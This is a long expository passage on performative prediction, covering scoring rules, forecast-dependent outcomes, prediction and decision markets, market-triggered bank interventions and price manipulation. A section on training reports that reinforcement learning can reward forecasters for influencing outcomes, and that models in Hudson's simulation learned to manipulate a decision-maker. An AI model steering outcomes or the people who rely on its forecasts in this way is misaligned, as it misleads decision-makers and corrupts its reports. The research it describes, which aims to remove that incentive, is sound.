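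Without enough curvature, retraining can fail even if influence is very weak. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score, has no curvature. On the line f(p) = 0.5 − 0.1(p − 0.5), a forecast of 100% produces a 45% chance. At that chance, a forecast of 0% has the smallest expected absolute error. But forecasting 0% produces a 55% chance, so the next forecast is 100% again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that retraining has no general guarantee if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

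A slope that is too steep causes similar swings under the Brier score. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is f(p) = 0.5 − 1.5(p − 0.5) for forecasts between 25% and 75%, and the curve is flat outside that range. Retraining from 60% gives 35%, 72.5%, 16.3% and 87.5%, after which the forecast alternates between 12.5% and 87.5% forever. Moving only halfway to the new value each time prevents this, as it did on the line f(p) = 1 − p. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves the related result that retraining on data from the last two rounds together, rather than from the last round alone, converges even when forecasts influence outcomes somewhat more strongly. Smaller steps don't help at an unstable fixed point such as the newspaper's 60% chance of a bank run.

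Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. The changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy to change.

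Estimating a probability near 50% to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 comparable outcomes per round. A lender can observe thousands before it retrains, but a newspaper cannot observe 1,000 similar banks reacting to the same forecast. For a one-off event, the forecaster can only work through the rounds hypothetically, which requires knowing f.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the condition on the slope by letting the forecaster randomise. An algorithm forecasts many cases in sequence and adjusts its forecasting rule after each outcome. The forecaster then picks one of those rules at random for each new case. After n cases, the average gap between forecasts and outcomes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even if f has jumps.

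The party guest who comes only if the host announces less than 50% illustrates the limits of this guarantee. If the host picks at random between 49.9% and 50.1%, such guests will come half the time, which matches his average forecast. But they come every time he says 49.9% and never when he says 50.1%, so his record looks good only if the two forecasts are treated as the same.

Honest forecasts can also score badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the worst expected loss. For example, if a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5), only a forecast of 50% is correct, but every other forecast has a better expected Brier score. Perdomo concludes that matching outcomes is too modest a goal, since a forecaster could do better by influencing events. That may suit a hospital that predicts disease in order to prevent it, but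 readers who want to rely on a published number have more reason to accept the worse score.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers train most machine-learning models by gradient descent. They compute how the penalty would change if the forecast moved slightly, and then move the forecast a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. On a forecast-dependent question, the expected Brier penalty changes at the rate

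2(p − f(p)) − f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The first term measures inaccuracy, and the other, the influence term, is the slope multiplied by the forecaster's stake. The two cancel at the score-maximising report, so training on the full expression leads there.

A stop-gradient makes the training software treat f(p) as a constant in this calculation. This removes the influence term and leaves 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same approach works for other smooth proper scoring rules that penalise every small inaccuracy. They also prove that training converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope there is small enough and the steps are short.

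Ordinary training on live questions has the same effect without a special instruction. Suppose a model publishes a forecast of 90%, and the developer moves it a tenth of the way towards the outcome once the question resolves. The new forecast is 91% if the event happened and 81% if it did not. Since the event had an 82% chance, the new forecast is 89.2% on average, a tenth of the way from 90% to 82%. The update uses only what happened after the 90% forecast, so it doesn't take into account how a different forecast would have changed the chance.

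If f has several fixed points, training does not compare their scores, which removes the incentive to pick whichever forecast makes the event most predictable. But training also does not favour the outcome in which the newspaper's bank survives. For the bank, the starting forecast decides which fixed point training reaches, as it did with repeated revision. When the forecast is close to 60%, a few unusual outcomes could decide which one it reaches.

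Oesterheld and colleagues extend the result to learning methods that minimise regret, which is the score a forecaster loses by not making the best possible report. If alternative forecasts are scored against the chances that the actual forecasts produced, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does, though the forecasts may keep jumping from one fixed point to another. If each alternative is instead scored against the chances it would have produced itself, low regret requires reports that maximise the score.

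Developers can therefore reintroduce the incentive by accident. A reinforcement-learning method that tries different forecasts and strengthens whichever scored best will reward forecasts for influencing the outcome. The same happens if a developer trains several models with a stop-gradient but keeps the one with the best total score on live questions. Even without such selection, a trained model's forecasts on new questions may serve a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

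### Many small traders

A designer can divide influence over the outcome among many people instead of changing how a forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues model a simplified prediction market in which each trader submits one forecast. The published price is the average of these forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the money. The function f then gives the event's probability at that price. Each trader receives a proper score for their own forecast.

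Under the Brier score, a trader with weight w does best when

own forecast − true chance = w × a × (own forecast − 0.5),

where a is the slope of f. Take a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.25, where a single forecaster would publish 95%. With ten equal traders, the price settles at about 81.0%, and with a hundred it settles at 80.1%.

One large trader can make the market price wrong. Suppose one trader has half the money and thousands of small traders share the rest. The large trader reports 85.1%, the small traders report 80.7%, and the published price is 82.9%. The true chance is 80.7%, as the small traders reported, so the price is 2.2 percentage points too high. If readers followed the small traders' forecasts instead of the price, the event would respond to those forecasts and these figures would no longer hold.

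The model assumes that every trader knows f and has no private information. It also fixes each trader's weight, whereas in a real market, small traders who knew the price was two cents too high could sell until it fell, if they had enough money to outlast the large trader. Oesterheld and colleagues did not establish when an equilibrium exists. If f has several fixed points, having more traders brings the price close to one of them but does not determine which.

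In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) reached a similar result for firms that use predictive models. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in the people who use its service. A firm with little performative power can gain little by steering its users, so it does nearly as well by fitting its model to existing data. If users spread evenly over firms with the same objective, the models approach a stable point as the number of firms grows.

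If the firms collude, their power adds up, and they choose the same models as a monopoly would. In the trading example, ten equal traders could each lower their expected penalty by about 0.01 by agreeing to report 95%. Each could then do even better by secretly reporting about 84%, close to the true chance, so the agreement would need a way to punish defectors. Firms with the same owners would not have this problem, and Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as a possible reason for collusion.

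### Paying for accuracy alone

The Brier score rewards predictability as well as accuracy, and a client could try to pay for accuracy alone. Chan proposes doing this with audits. For example, a court can order a financial institution that misreports an important figure to hand over its documents. In Chan's model, the client fines a forecaster who fails an audit, and the chance of failing grows with the squared distance between the report and the true probability.

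Adding such fines to the Brier score reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. With a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.2, a fine equal to the largest possible Brier penalty lowers the score-maximising report from 90% to about 84%. A fine five times as large lowers it to about 81%. Some exaggeration always raises the expected score, even after the fine, because when the exaggeration is very small, the gain is proportional to its size and the expected fine to its square.

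Chan therefore replaces the score with a fixed salary, minus any fine for reporting a wrong probability. The forecaster's pay no longer depends on the outcome, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. This works for any slope, but it requires an auditor who can recognise a wrong probability. As Chan acknowledges, an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one, and it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. Documents might reveal that a forecaster privately believed something else, but a forecaster who did no research would have no such belief to uncover. The auditor would also have to compare the report with the fixed point, whereas Chan compares it with the probability before publication.

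Boeken and colleagues replace the auditor with repeated outcomes. They use several outcomes that follow the same forecast to estimate how far it was from the true chance, and they penalise only that distance. With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, their formula for the Brier score reduces to

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Suppose a forecaster publishes an 80% chance of a jam on each of two similar roads. The penalty is 0.04 if both roads jam, 0.64 if neither does, and −0.16 (a reward) if only one does. If the roads are independent, the expected penalty is (p − q)², where p is the published chance and q is the true chance. It is zero when the true chance is also 80%. The expected penalty depends only on the gap between p and q, so the forecaster gains nothing by making jams more predictable. If a correct forecast exists, honest reporting gives the lowest possible expected penalty, even if f is very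 steep.

The rule needs at least two outcomes with the same chance, so it can't be used for most questions about a single election or bank. The outcomes also have to be independent. If one storm either blocks both roads or leaves both open, y₁ always equals y₂ and the formula becomes the ordinary Brier score, with its usual incentive. Every fixed point has an expected penalty of zero, so the newspaper's score would give it no reason to prefer a 90% chance of a bank run to a 10% chance.

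### Forecasters who compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the reward for influence by adding a competitor. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If one forecaster makes an event more predictable, the others' scores rise too, and the gain cancels out.

To see how the cancelling works, suppose a newspaper publishes the average of Ann's and Ben's forecasts. The true chance is 70% if it publishes 70%, and changes by 0.6 points for each point the published figure moves (a slope of 0.6). Both start at 70%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.210 each. If Ann switches to 90%, the newspaper publishes 80% and the true chance becomes 76%. Ann's expected penalty falls to 0.202, so the ordinary Brier score would reward her for exaggerating. But Ben's falls further, to 0.186, because he also benefits from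 the more predictable event and his forecast is closer to the true chance. Under joint scoring, Ann ends up 0.016 behind him. In this example, honest reporting remains best for both of them as long as the slope is below 1.

Hudson's theorem covers conditional forecasts, such as forecasts of an event's chance under each of two policies. If the event has a 50% chance under policy A and a 25% chance under policy B, a single forecaster could gain by understating the chance under A, so that a government that wants the event chooses B.

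With two forecasters, the government can judge each policy by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster says 20% for A, the other can truthfully say 50%. The government then chooses A, and the honest forecaster beats the dishonest one by 0.09 on average. If one forecaster instead claims 90% for B, the government chooses B whatever the other says about B, so the other can truthfully say 25% and win by 0.42. Hudson proved that with two or more forecasters, the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium, and every forecaster is honest about that option. Nobody gains by lying about the other options, but small lies about them may not lower a forecaster's score. Among rules that treat all forecasters, options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can give this guarantee.

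The options also have to describe the decision in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what she would order at each. A forecaster can still influence her choice of dish, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that she orders something cheap. Adding detail reduces this influence but quickly increases the number of options. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can find the best option by repeatedly choosing between two halves of the list, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

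Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision-maker. The training deliberately let the models learn from their effect on the decision. Models trained on their own scores became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

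In one version, each model competed against an identical copy of itself. This had almost the same effect as a stop-gradient, because the copy gained exactly as much from any influence as the model did. In another version, the two competitors made slightly different predictions. When models were already manipulative, this second version removed the manipulation faster and more completely than a stop-gradient did. Hudson suggests this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The simulation supports the theorem's logic, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with real forecasters and real decisions.

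Collusion is less of a problem here than in a market, since the forecasters can't all raise their scores together. But if two forecasters tell the same lie, both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Two forecasters who have bet on a bank's failure could therefore agree on a false forecast without lowering their scores, though either could gain by breaking the agreement.

Hudson's proof also assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. When they don't, a better-informed forecaster earns the most on questions that the others misjudge. If a rival is 30 percentage points wrong about one policy and right about another, the better-informed one expects to win 0.09 if the government chooses the first policy and nothing if it chooses the second. The better-informed forecaster no longer has an incentive to steer the government towards predictable policies, but now has one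 to steer it towards policies that the rival misjudges.

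## Forecasts that trigger decisions

Voters and depositors react to a forecast by the thousands, but a single decision by a regulator can cause a large jump in the response function.

Suppose a bank will fail with probability 70% if the regulator leaves it alone and 10% if the regulator rescues it. The regulator rescues the bank whenever the price in a prediction market on its failure is 50 cents or more. The response function f(p) is then 0.7 for prices below 50% and 0.1 for prices from 50% up. If contracts trade at 70 cents, a rescue will follow and they are worth only 10 cents, so traders sell. If the price falls to 10 cents, there will be no rescue and the contracts are worth 70 cents, so traders buy. No price is consistent, because f drops from 0.7 to 0.1 at 50% and never equals p. The least inaccurate price is just under 50 cents, which is still 20 points too low.

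The traders in this example know both probabilities, but they can express them only through a single price. The regulator reads that price as a measure of the bank's condition, while the traders set it according to what they expect to happen after the regulator acts.

The regulator could restore a consistent price by reacting gradually. Suppose it never intervenes at 40% or below, always intervenes at 60% or above, and in between intervenes at random, with a probability that rises steadily with the price. A price of 47.5% is then correct, because it leads to a rescue 37.5% of the time, and with that chance of rescue the bank fails 47.5% of the time. But in five cases out of eight, the regulator withholds a rescue that could have saved the bank, just to keep the market price accurate.

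If the regulator's own inspectors already knew that the bank was in danger, the regulator could rescue it whatever the price was. The curve would be flat at 10% and the price would be 10%, but the regulator would have learned nothing from the market. The problem is harder when an authority knows something and wants to learn the rest from prices.

### How much the authority has to know already

A central bank that wants 2% inflation might adjust interest rates until private forecasters predict 2%. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of this kind typically leaves no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning that no set of forecasts is correct given the policy it leads to. If the policy succeeds, every forecast is 2% whatever has happened to the economy, so the central bank can't tell from the forecasts which way to move interest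 rates.

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. They also found that looser rules, under which the bank merely responds to forecasts, are prone to multiple equilibria. *Indeterminacy from Inflation Forecast Targeting* argues that multiple equilibria are not a real problem for policymakers, because people could learn the expectations needed for only one of them. This argument does not apply to cases where no equilibrium exists.

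In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009), Bond, Goldstein and Prescott worked out how good the authority's own information has to be. In their model, traders know a firm's true condition, while the authority has a rough estimate of it and can see the share price. The authority might be a bank supervisor, or a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the chief executive is either bad and expected by shareholders to be replaced, or not quite bad enough to replace.

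Suppose a bank's shares would be worth between $2 and $8 without help, and help adds $2. The regulator wants to help only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $5. A price of $5.50 could then mean that the shares are worth $3.50 without help and traders expect help, or that they are worth $5.50 without help and traders expect none. Because these two values are $2 apart, the regulator can always rule one out if its own estimate is never wrong by as much as $1. If it estimates $3.90, for example, the value without help can't be $5.50, so the regulator helps, and the price turns out to be right.

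In general, the regulator can get the decisions it wants if its largest possible error is less than half of what the intervention adds. If larger errors are possible, no equilibrium produces those decisions, and if the possible errors are large enough, there is no equilibrium at all. Bond and colleagues interpret the absence of any equilibrium as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money. The exact limit depends on their assumption that errors have a maximum size. A regulator whose estimate is occasionally very wrong could never fully rule out either explanation.

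The regulator may also intervene too often just below the limit. If traders expect help for banks slightly above the $5 line, those banks' shares rise to the same prices as weaker banks' shares. The regulator then can't always tell the two groups apart, and it sometimes helps both, as traders expected.

The problem disappears if intervention lowers the share price, as when a regulator sells a bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors. Weaker banks then always have lower share prices, so the regulator can infer a bank's condition from the price alone. Where intervention raises the price, Bond and colleagues suggest watching several of the firm's securities, publishing the regulator's own information, or opening a market on whether the regulator will act. If prices in that market imply a 95% chance of help, a share price of $5.50 almost certainly includes the $2.

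These results assume that prices reflect what traders know. Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that intervention can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. For example, a speculator who discovers that a bank is in trouble may have little reason to bet against its shares if a falling price will lead to a rescue.

### Bonds that convert at a market price

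After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, some economists proposed that banks issue contingent capital, bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into difficulty. Conversion reduces the bank's debt without a public bailout. Many of these economists wanted the share price to trigger conversion, because accounting figures respond slowly to trouble.

*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) argued that if a bank's bond converts into shares when the share price falls below a set level, the shares generally have several possible prices or none. Suppose the bond converts if the share price is below $5. If conversion adds $2 to each share, at the bondholders' expense, shares worth $3.50 without conversion have no consistent price. At $3.50 the bond converts, which makes the shares worth $5.50, but at $5.50 it does not convert, so they are worth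 only $3.50. If conversion instead takes $2 from each share, shares worth $5.50 without conversion have two consistent prices. Traders who expect no conversion pay $5.50, so the bond does not convert, while traders who expect conversion pay $3.50, which triggers it.

On this analysis, there is a single price only if conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. But then conversion can't punish the shareholders and managers of a bank that took too much risk, and punishing them was one of the attractions of the idea.

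The requirement turned out to be too strict. *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2019) identifies an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's main theorem, and shows that a single price can exist when conversion penalises shareholders. *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2015) explains why. If the value of the bank's assets changes without sudden jumps, traders see conversion coming and mark the shares down gradually. The share price must therefore be the same just before and just after conversion, and only one asset value puts the price exactly at the trigger at that moment.

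The case with no price is harder to rule out. It remains when conversion favours shareholders and the bond has a fixed repayment date. For bonds that never mature, it arises only under conditions that Pennacchi and Tchistyi consider unrealistic. By 2015, banks had issued more than 300 of these bonds, raising over $360 billion, but every one used an accounting trigger, so markets had provided no test.

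In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested market triggers in a laboratory with 424 students in 34 sessions. In each period, ten students traded an asset worth between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Conversion raised or lowered its value by $2, and was the right decision only if the asset was worth less than $5 without it. In some sessions, conversion followed automatically if the median price was below $5. In others, three students acted as regulators and decided whether to convert. They saw the median price but not the asset's value, and earned money for deciding correctly. The experimenters carried out one of their decisions, chosen at random.

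Without any conversion, prices were typically about 20 cents from the asset's value. With conversion, many decisions were wrong when the value was close to $5:

| Who or what decided | Effect of conversion on the asset | Value without conversion | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | +$2 | $4.40–$4.99 | 58% |
| Automatic trigger | −$2 | $5.00–$5.59 | 67% |
| Regulator | +$2 | $4.40–$4.99 | 34% |
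| Regulator | +$2 | $5.00–$5.59 | 50% |
| Regulator | −$2 | $5.00–$5.59 | 45% |

The last row is surprising because theory predicts no difficulty when a regulator decides and conversion lowers the price. The students seem to have used $5 as a simple cutoff instead of working out which values could have produced the price they saw.

Not all of these errors are evidence of a missing or ambiguous equilibrium. To encourage trade, the experimenters made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of the ten traders, and nobody knew which group they were in. A trader who saw a value of $4.80 couldn't tell whether the value that counted was $4.80 or $5.40, so the design itself created some confusion near $5. When conversion added $2, theory predicted that the automatic trigger would have no consistent price for any value from $3 to $5. Prices were badly off throughout that range, but wrong decisions were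 mostly at the top of it.

In a third set of sessions, traders could also trade tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted, as Bond and colleagues had suggested. Prices then tracked values better, and errors occurred over a narrower range of values, but they were almost as frequent overall. In a later experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that a regulator made fewer errors than an automatic trigger when conversion lowered the share price, but that the trigger did better in several settings when conversion raised the price.

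### Forecasting each option separately

The usual solution to the regulator's problem is to forecast what will happen under each option. One market forecasts whether the bank will fail if the regulator rescues it, and another whether it will fail if the regulator doesn't. The prices can be 10% and 70% at the same time. The regulator sees that a rescue is better and carries it out, and both forecasts remain correct. The organiser then settles the first market as usual and refunds all bets in the second.

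The economist Robin Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999. A trader who wants a particular decision may try to push the prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found that suspicion of this alone led managers to choose worse policies. But the refunds cause problems even when forecasters don't care which decision is made.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that an expert whose forecast determines a decision can get a better score by giving a false forecast. Suppose option A would succeed 50% of the time and option B 20% of the time. A decision-maker asks one expert for both probabilities, picks the option with the higher one, and scores the expert only on that option. If the expert answers honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the expert says 10% for A and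 20% for B, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The lie lowers the chance of success from 50% to 20%. The expert's record does not show this, because the forecast for B is exactly right and nobody ever tries A.

Paying experts only for improving on the previous forecast can still reward them for lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 67% chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert to trade knows that solar's real chance is 33% and agrees with the wind forecast. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company builds wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, which is the worse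 investment, and she is rewarded for her solar correction with an expected Brier score gain of 0.11.

No scoring formula can give experts a reason to report their true beliefs about every option if the decision-maker always picks the one that looks best. Two experts might agree about option B but disagree about option A. If the decision-maker is certain not to try A, any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so no formula can give each of them a reason to report their own belief about A.

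### Leaving every option some chance

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the expert's score by that chance. Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking option with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. The expert's score is then multiplied by 10 if the 10% option is chosen, and by about 1.1 if the 90% option is chosen. On average, this weighting cancels out the probabilities, so the expert expects the same total as if the decision-maker had tried both options and scored both forecasts in full.

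| Report on A (report on B is 20%) | Expected penalty, best-looking option always chosen | Expected penalty, 90/10 choice with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Understating A's chances still makes B more likely to be chosen, but that change no longer affects the expert's expected penalty. The lie only adds its squared error, 0.4² = 0.16, to that penalty. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee honest reporting only if every option has some chance of being chosen, and that any such chances will do if the scores are weighted to match. The guarantee covers each forecast by itself, so a trader who can trade more than once may still gain by misleading others and correcting them later.

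The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that everyone believes is worse. A 90/10 choice lowers the chance of success from 50% to 47%. A 99/1 choice lowers it only to 49.7%, but makes the scores much more erratic. If B is drawn and succeeds, an expert who honestly gave it 20% receives a penalty of 0.64 × 100 = 64, whereas an ordinary Brier penalty cannot exceed 1. An expert who could not afford such a loss would want a high fee to take part.

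Forecasters also have to believe that the regulator will follow the lottery, which means sometimes leaving a bank alone even when the regulator thinks the bank has a 70% chance of failing. If they think the regulator would quietly ignore the result, they have no reason to give careful, honest forecasts of what would happen without a rescue. A company testing two advertisements can easily run such a lottery, but a regulator would have trouble explaining to depositors that it had decided at random not to rescue their bank.

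It is also awkward to run this as an ordinary market, because a contract's payout has to depend on the chosen option's probability of being selected, which nobody knows during trading. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed tradable contracts with the same expected payoff as the reweighted scores, though the actual payoffs can differ. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that transfers the market creator's risk to a third party.

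A decision-maker willing to rely on a single expert can avoid the lottery by asking for a recommendation. One suitable rule gives the expert one point if the chosen option succeeds and subtracts the Brier penalty on the expert's forecast for that option. An honest expert expects to score 0.25 with A and 0.04 with B, so they recommend A and forecast it correctly. The bonus rewards the result the decision-maker wants, whereas in the bank-run example the same bonus was dangerous because it rewarded the newspaper for a run.

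Chen and colleagues proved that such rules exist for a broad class of goals, including maximising expected profit. But the expert has no reason to be accurate about options they don't recommend, and how to share the reward among several experts was still an open problem.

### Prices that reflect why someone chose an option

Even if every forecaster is honest, a conditional price may not show what effect an option would have. It gives the chance of an outcome if the authority chooses that option, and the choice itself may reveal information about how likely the outcome is.

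Suppose a bank is equally likely to be sound or weak. A sound bank fails 10% of the time if left alone and 5% of the time if rescued. For a weak bank, the figures are 70% and 30%. Inspectors will find out which it is, and traders expect the regulator to rescue it only if it is weak. The correct price is therefore 30% for "fails if rescued" and 10% for "fails if left alone." Someone who took these prices to show the effect of a rescue would conclude that it triples the risk of failure, although a rescue reduces the risk for both kinds of bank. Averaged over both kinds, the risk is 17.5% with a rescue and 40% without one.

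This matters most for proposals to let markets choose policies. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government, voters would decide what they want to achieve, and markets would forecast which policies would achieve it. If officials adopt some policies only in good times, those policies will look better than they are.

The gap closes if the choice reveals nothing that traders don't already know. One way to achieve this is to decide strictly by the prices, as soon as trading ends. Earlier prices can mislead even when no official has private information. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success, while a study due next month will show with equal probability that B's chance is 70% or 20%. Today B's average chance is 45%, so A is the better choice. But if the decision will follow the study, B will be chosen only if the result is good, so its conditional price today is already 70%. Someone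 who acted on today's prices would wrongly pick B, but the prices will be right once the study is out.

Choosing at random also works, because a random choice reveals nothing about the bank, but making only a few of the decisions this way barely helps. If a coin toss replaces the inspectors' judgement in one case out of ten, the two prices move only from 30% and 10% to about 29% and 13%. To get the true figures of 17.5% and 40%, the organiser would have to refund all bets except those on cases decided by the coin. Traders would then have little reason to do research, because nine bets in ten would be refunded.

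Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, describe an attempt in autumn 2025, funded by the online organisation Scroll DAO, to build a market system for group reasoning and decisions. They concluded that turning market forecasts into real decisions appears to be a hard problem in general, and that their own framework had no principled way to do it. They recommended returning to basic questions, such as whether the system should act or only advise.

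If the market only advises officials, they will also use their private information when they choose, which will distort the conditional prices. If the prices alone determine the decision, that distortion disappears, but forecasters can gain by understating the better option's prospects unless the worse option still has some chance of being chosen.

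## Trading to change the outcome, and changing the outcome to win

Once officials, donors or journalists rely on a market price, somebody may be willing to lose money to move it. Suppose a rival pushes the market's probability that a bank will fail from 20% to 60%, hoping to frighten the bank's depositors. The rival expects to lose on the trade but gain from the bank run. This is price manipulation, trading to move a market's published probability for a purpose other than profit on the trade. In outcome manipulation, a trader tries to change the event, or what the source that settles the question reports, to win a bet. For example, a trader might buy contracts that pay if the bank fails and then spread a rumour that starts a run.

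Insider traders profit from knowing something that other traders don't, as when a clerk who has seen a bank's accounts bets that it will fail. Such a bet usually moves the price closer to the truth. It doesn't make the bank more likely to fail unless depositors react to the price, though news reports often call such traders manipulators.

### Moving a price to influence an event

Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* printed daily prices from a market in which a party's price stood for its expected share of the vote. The Free Democrats were at 4.23%, below the 5% that a German party normally needs to win seats. *When Predictions Become News* quotes an email in which the party's local headquarters urged members to buy the party's contracts. Headquarters wrote that many citizens mistook the prices for poll results, so it was important to raise the party's price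 in the last days of the campaign.

The email proves that the party tried to move the price, but not that it succeeded. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that historical cases rarely show whether an attempt worked, because it is hard to estimate what the price would have been without it.

Motives can be just as hard to establish. On 23 October 2012, a large order on the betting site Intrade pushed Mitt Romney's price in the US presidential race from just under 41 cents to nearly 49. The price soon fell back, and nobody has confirmed who placed the order or why. In 2024, some observers suspected that huge bets on Donald Trump were an influence campaign. The bettor turned out to be a French investor who had paid for his own polls and seems to have wanted a profit.

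When somebody pushes a price too far, other traders have a reason to push it back. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied a century of election betting and placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election. They found that attempts to move prices were costly and that other traders quickly reversed them. In an interview with Kalshi, Strumpf said that the losing side in historical markets always accused the other of pumping in money, and that he found the accusations false. But Rasooly and Rozzi, citing Rhode and Strumpf's earlier research, write that politicians did sometimes bet on themselves, hoping to raise their odds.

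A manipulator's expected loss can be much smaller than the amount spent. In December 2025, raising Kalshi's price for JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have taken a little over $30,000. At an average price of 31.5 cents, $30,000 buys about 95,000 contracts. If each is worth 30 cents, the buyer's expected loss is only about $1,400. The buyer could still lose the whole $30,000 and would have to buy again each time other traders pushed the price back down.

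### How long a false price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi measured this with a randomised experiment on Manifold, a site whose traders used a currency they could turn into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, the researchers chose at random whether to raise the probability by 5 points, lower it by 5 or do nothing, so their trades reflected no information about the events.

At first, the trades opened a gap of 10 points between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the effect lasted two months.

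Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the original gap disappeared in the first week.

| Feature of the market | Gap closed in markets with the feature | Gap closed in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

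Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' model, in which traders bet against a price they think is wrong but stop before correcting it fully, to avoid risking too much money. They correct it even less if they treat the price as evidence and move their own beliefs towards it. A Metaculus forecast gives them another estimate to consider.

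These were very small markets. The researchers excluded any in which a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, worth $2 in donations. In a follow-up experiment, they used a currency that traders could exchange for dollars and moved 110 markets by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 per trade. Prices again partly recovered, but a gap remained for the six days with complete data. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a false price might last longer in a very large market, because correcting it costs more and other traders may assume that a large bet reflects real knowledge.

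### Thin markets and large traders in 2026

Many markets on the 2026 midterms were also cheap to move. In *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 markets on congressional races as they stood on 10 August. On Polymarket, 87% of the markets had less than $10,000 in trades. A $100 trade would have moved the price by at least 5 cents in 69% of the markets there with current orders. The busiest 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 68% of the trading, and ten wallets accounted for 17%. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. Trading usually grows before election day, so some of these markets may have become harder to move by November.

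Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated how a rich trader with a mistaken belief affects a price. The price moved in proportion to the trader's share of the market's money and the size of the mistake. It stayed wrong longer when other traders copied the market price or were slow to update their beliefs. Much of the evidence that election markets are accurate comes from sites that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, but Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

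Kalshi says its larger markets correct themselves quickly. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that a trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt in a market on the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, and that a company study found the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has a commercial interest in this result, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

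A quick return to the earlier price doesn't show that that price was right, either. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket both favoured Pratt to finish second before the primary, although the largest polls had him third. During the count, Kalshi reported that his chance of reaching the runoff had fallen from 82% to 23%, and later put it at 1%.

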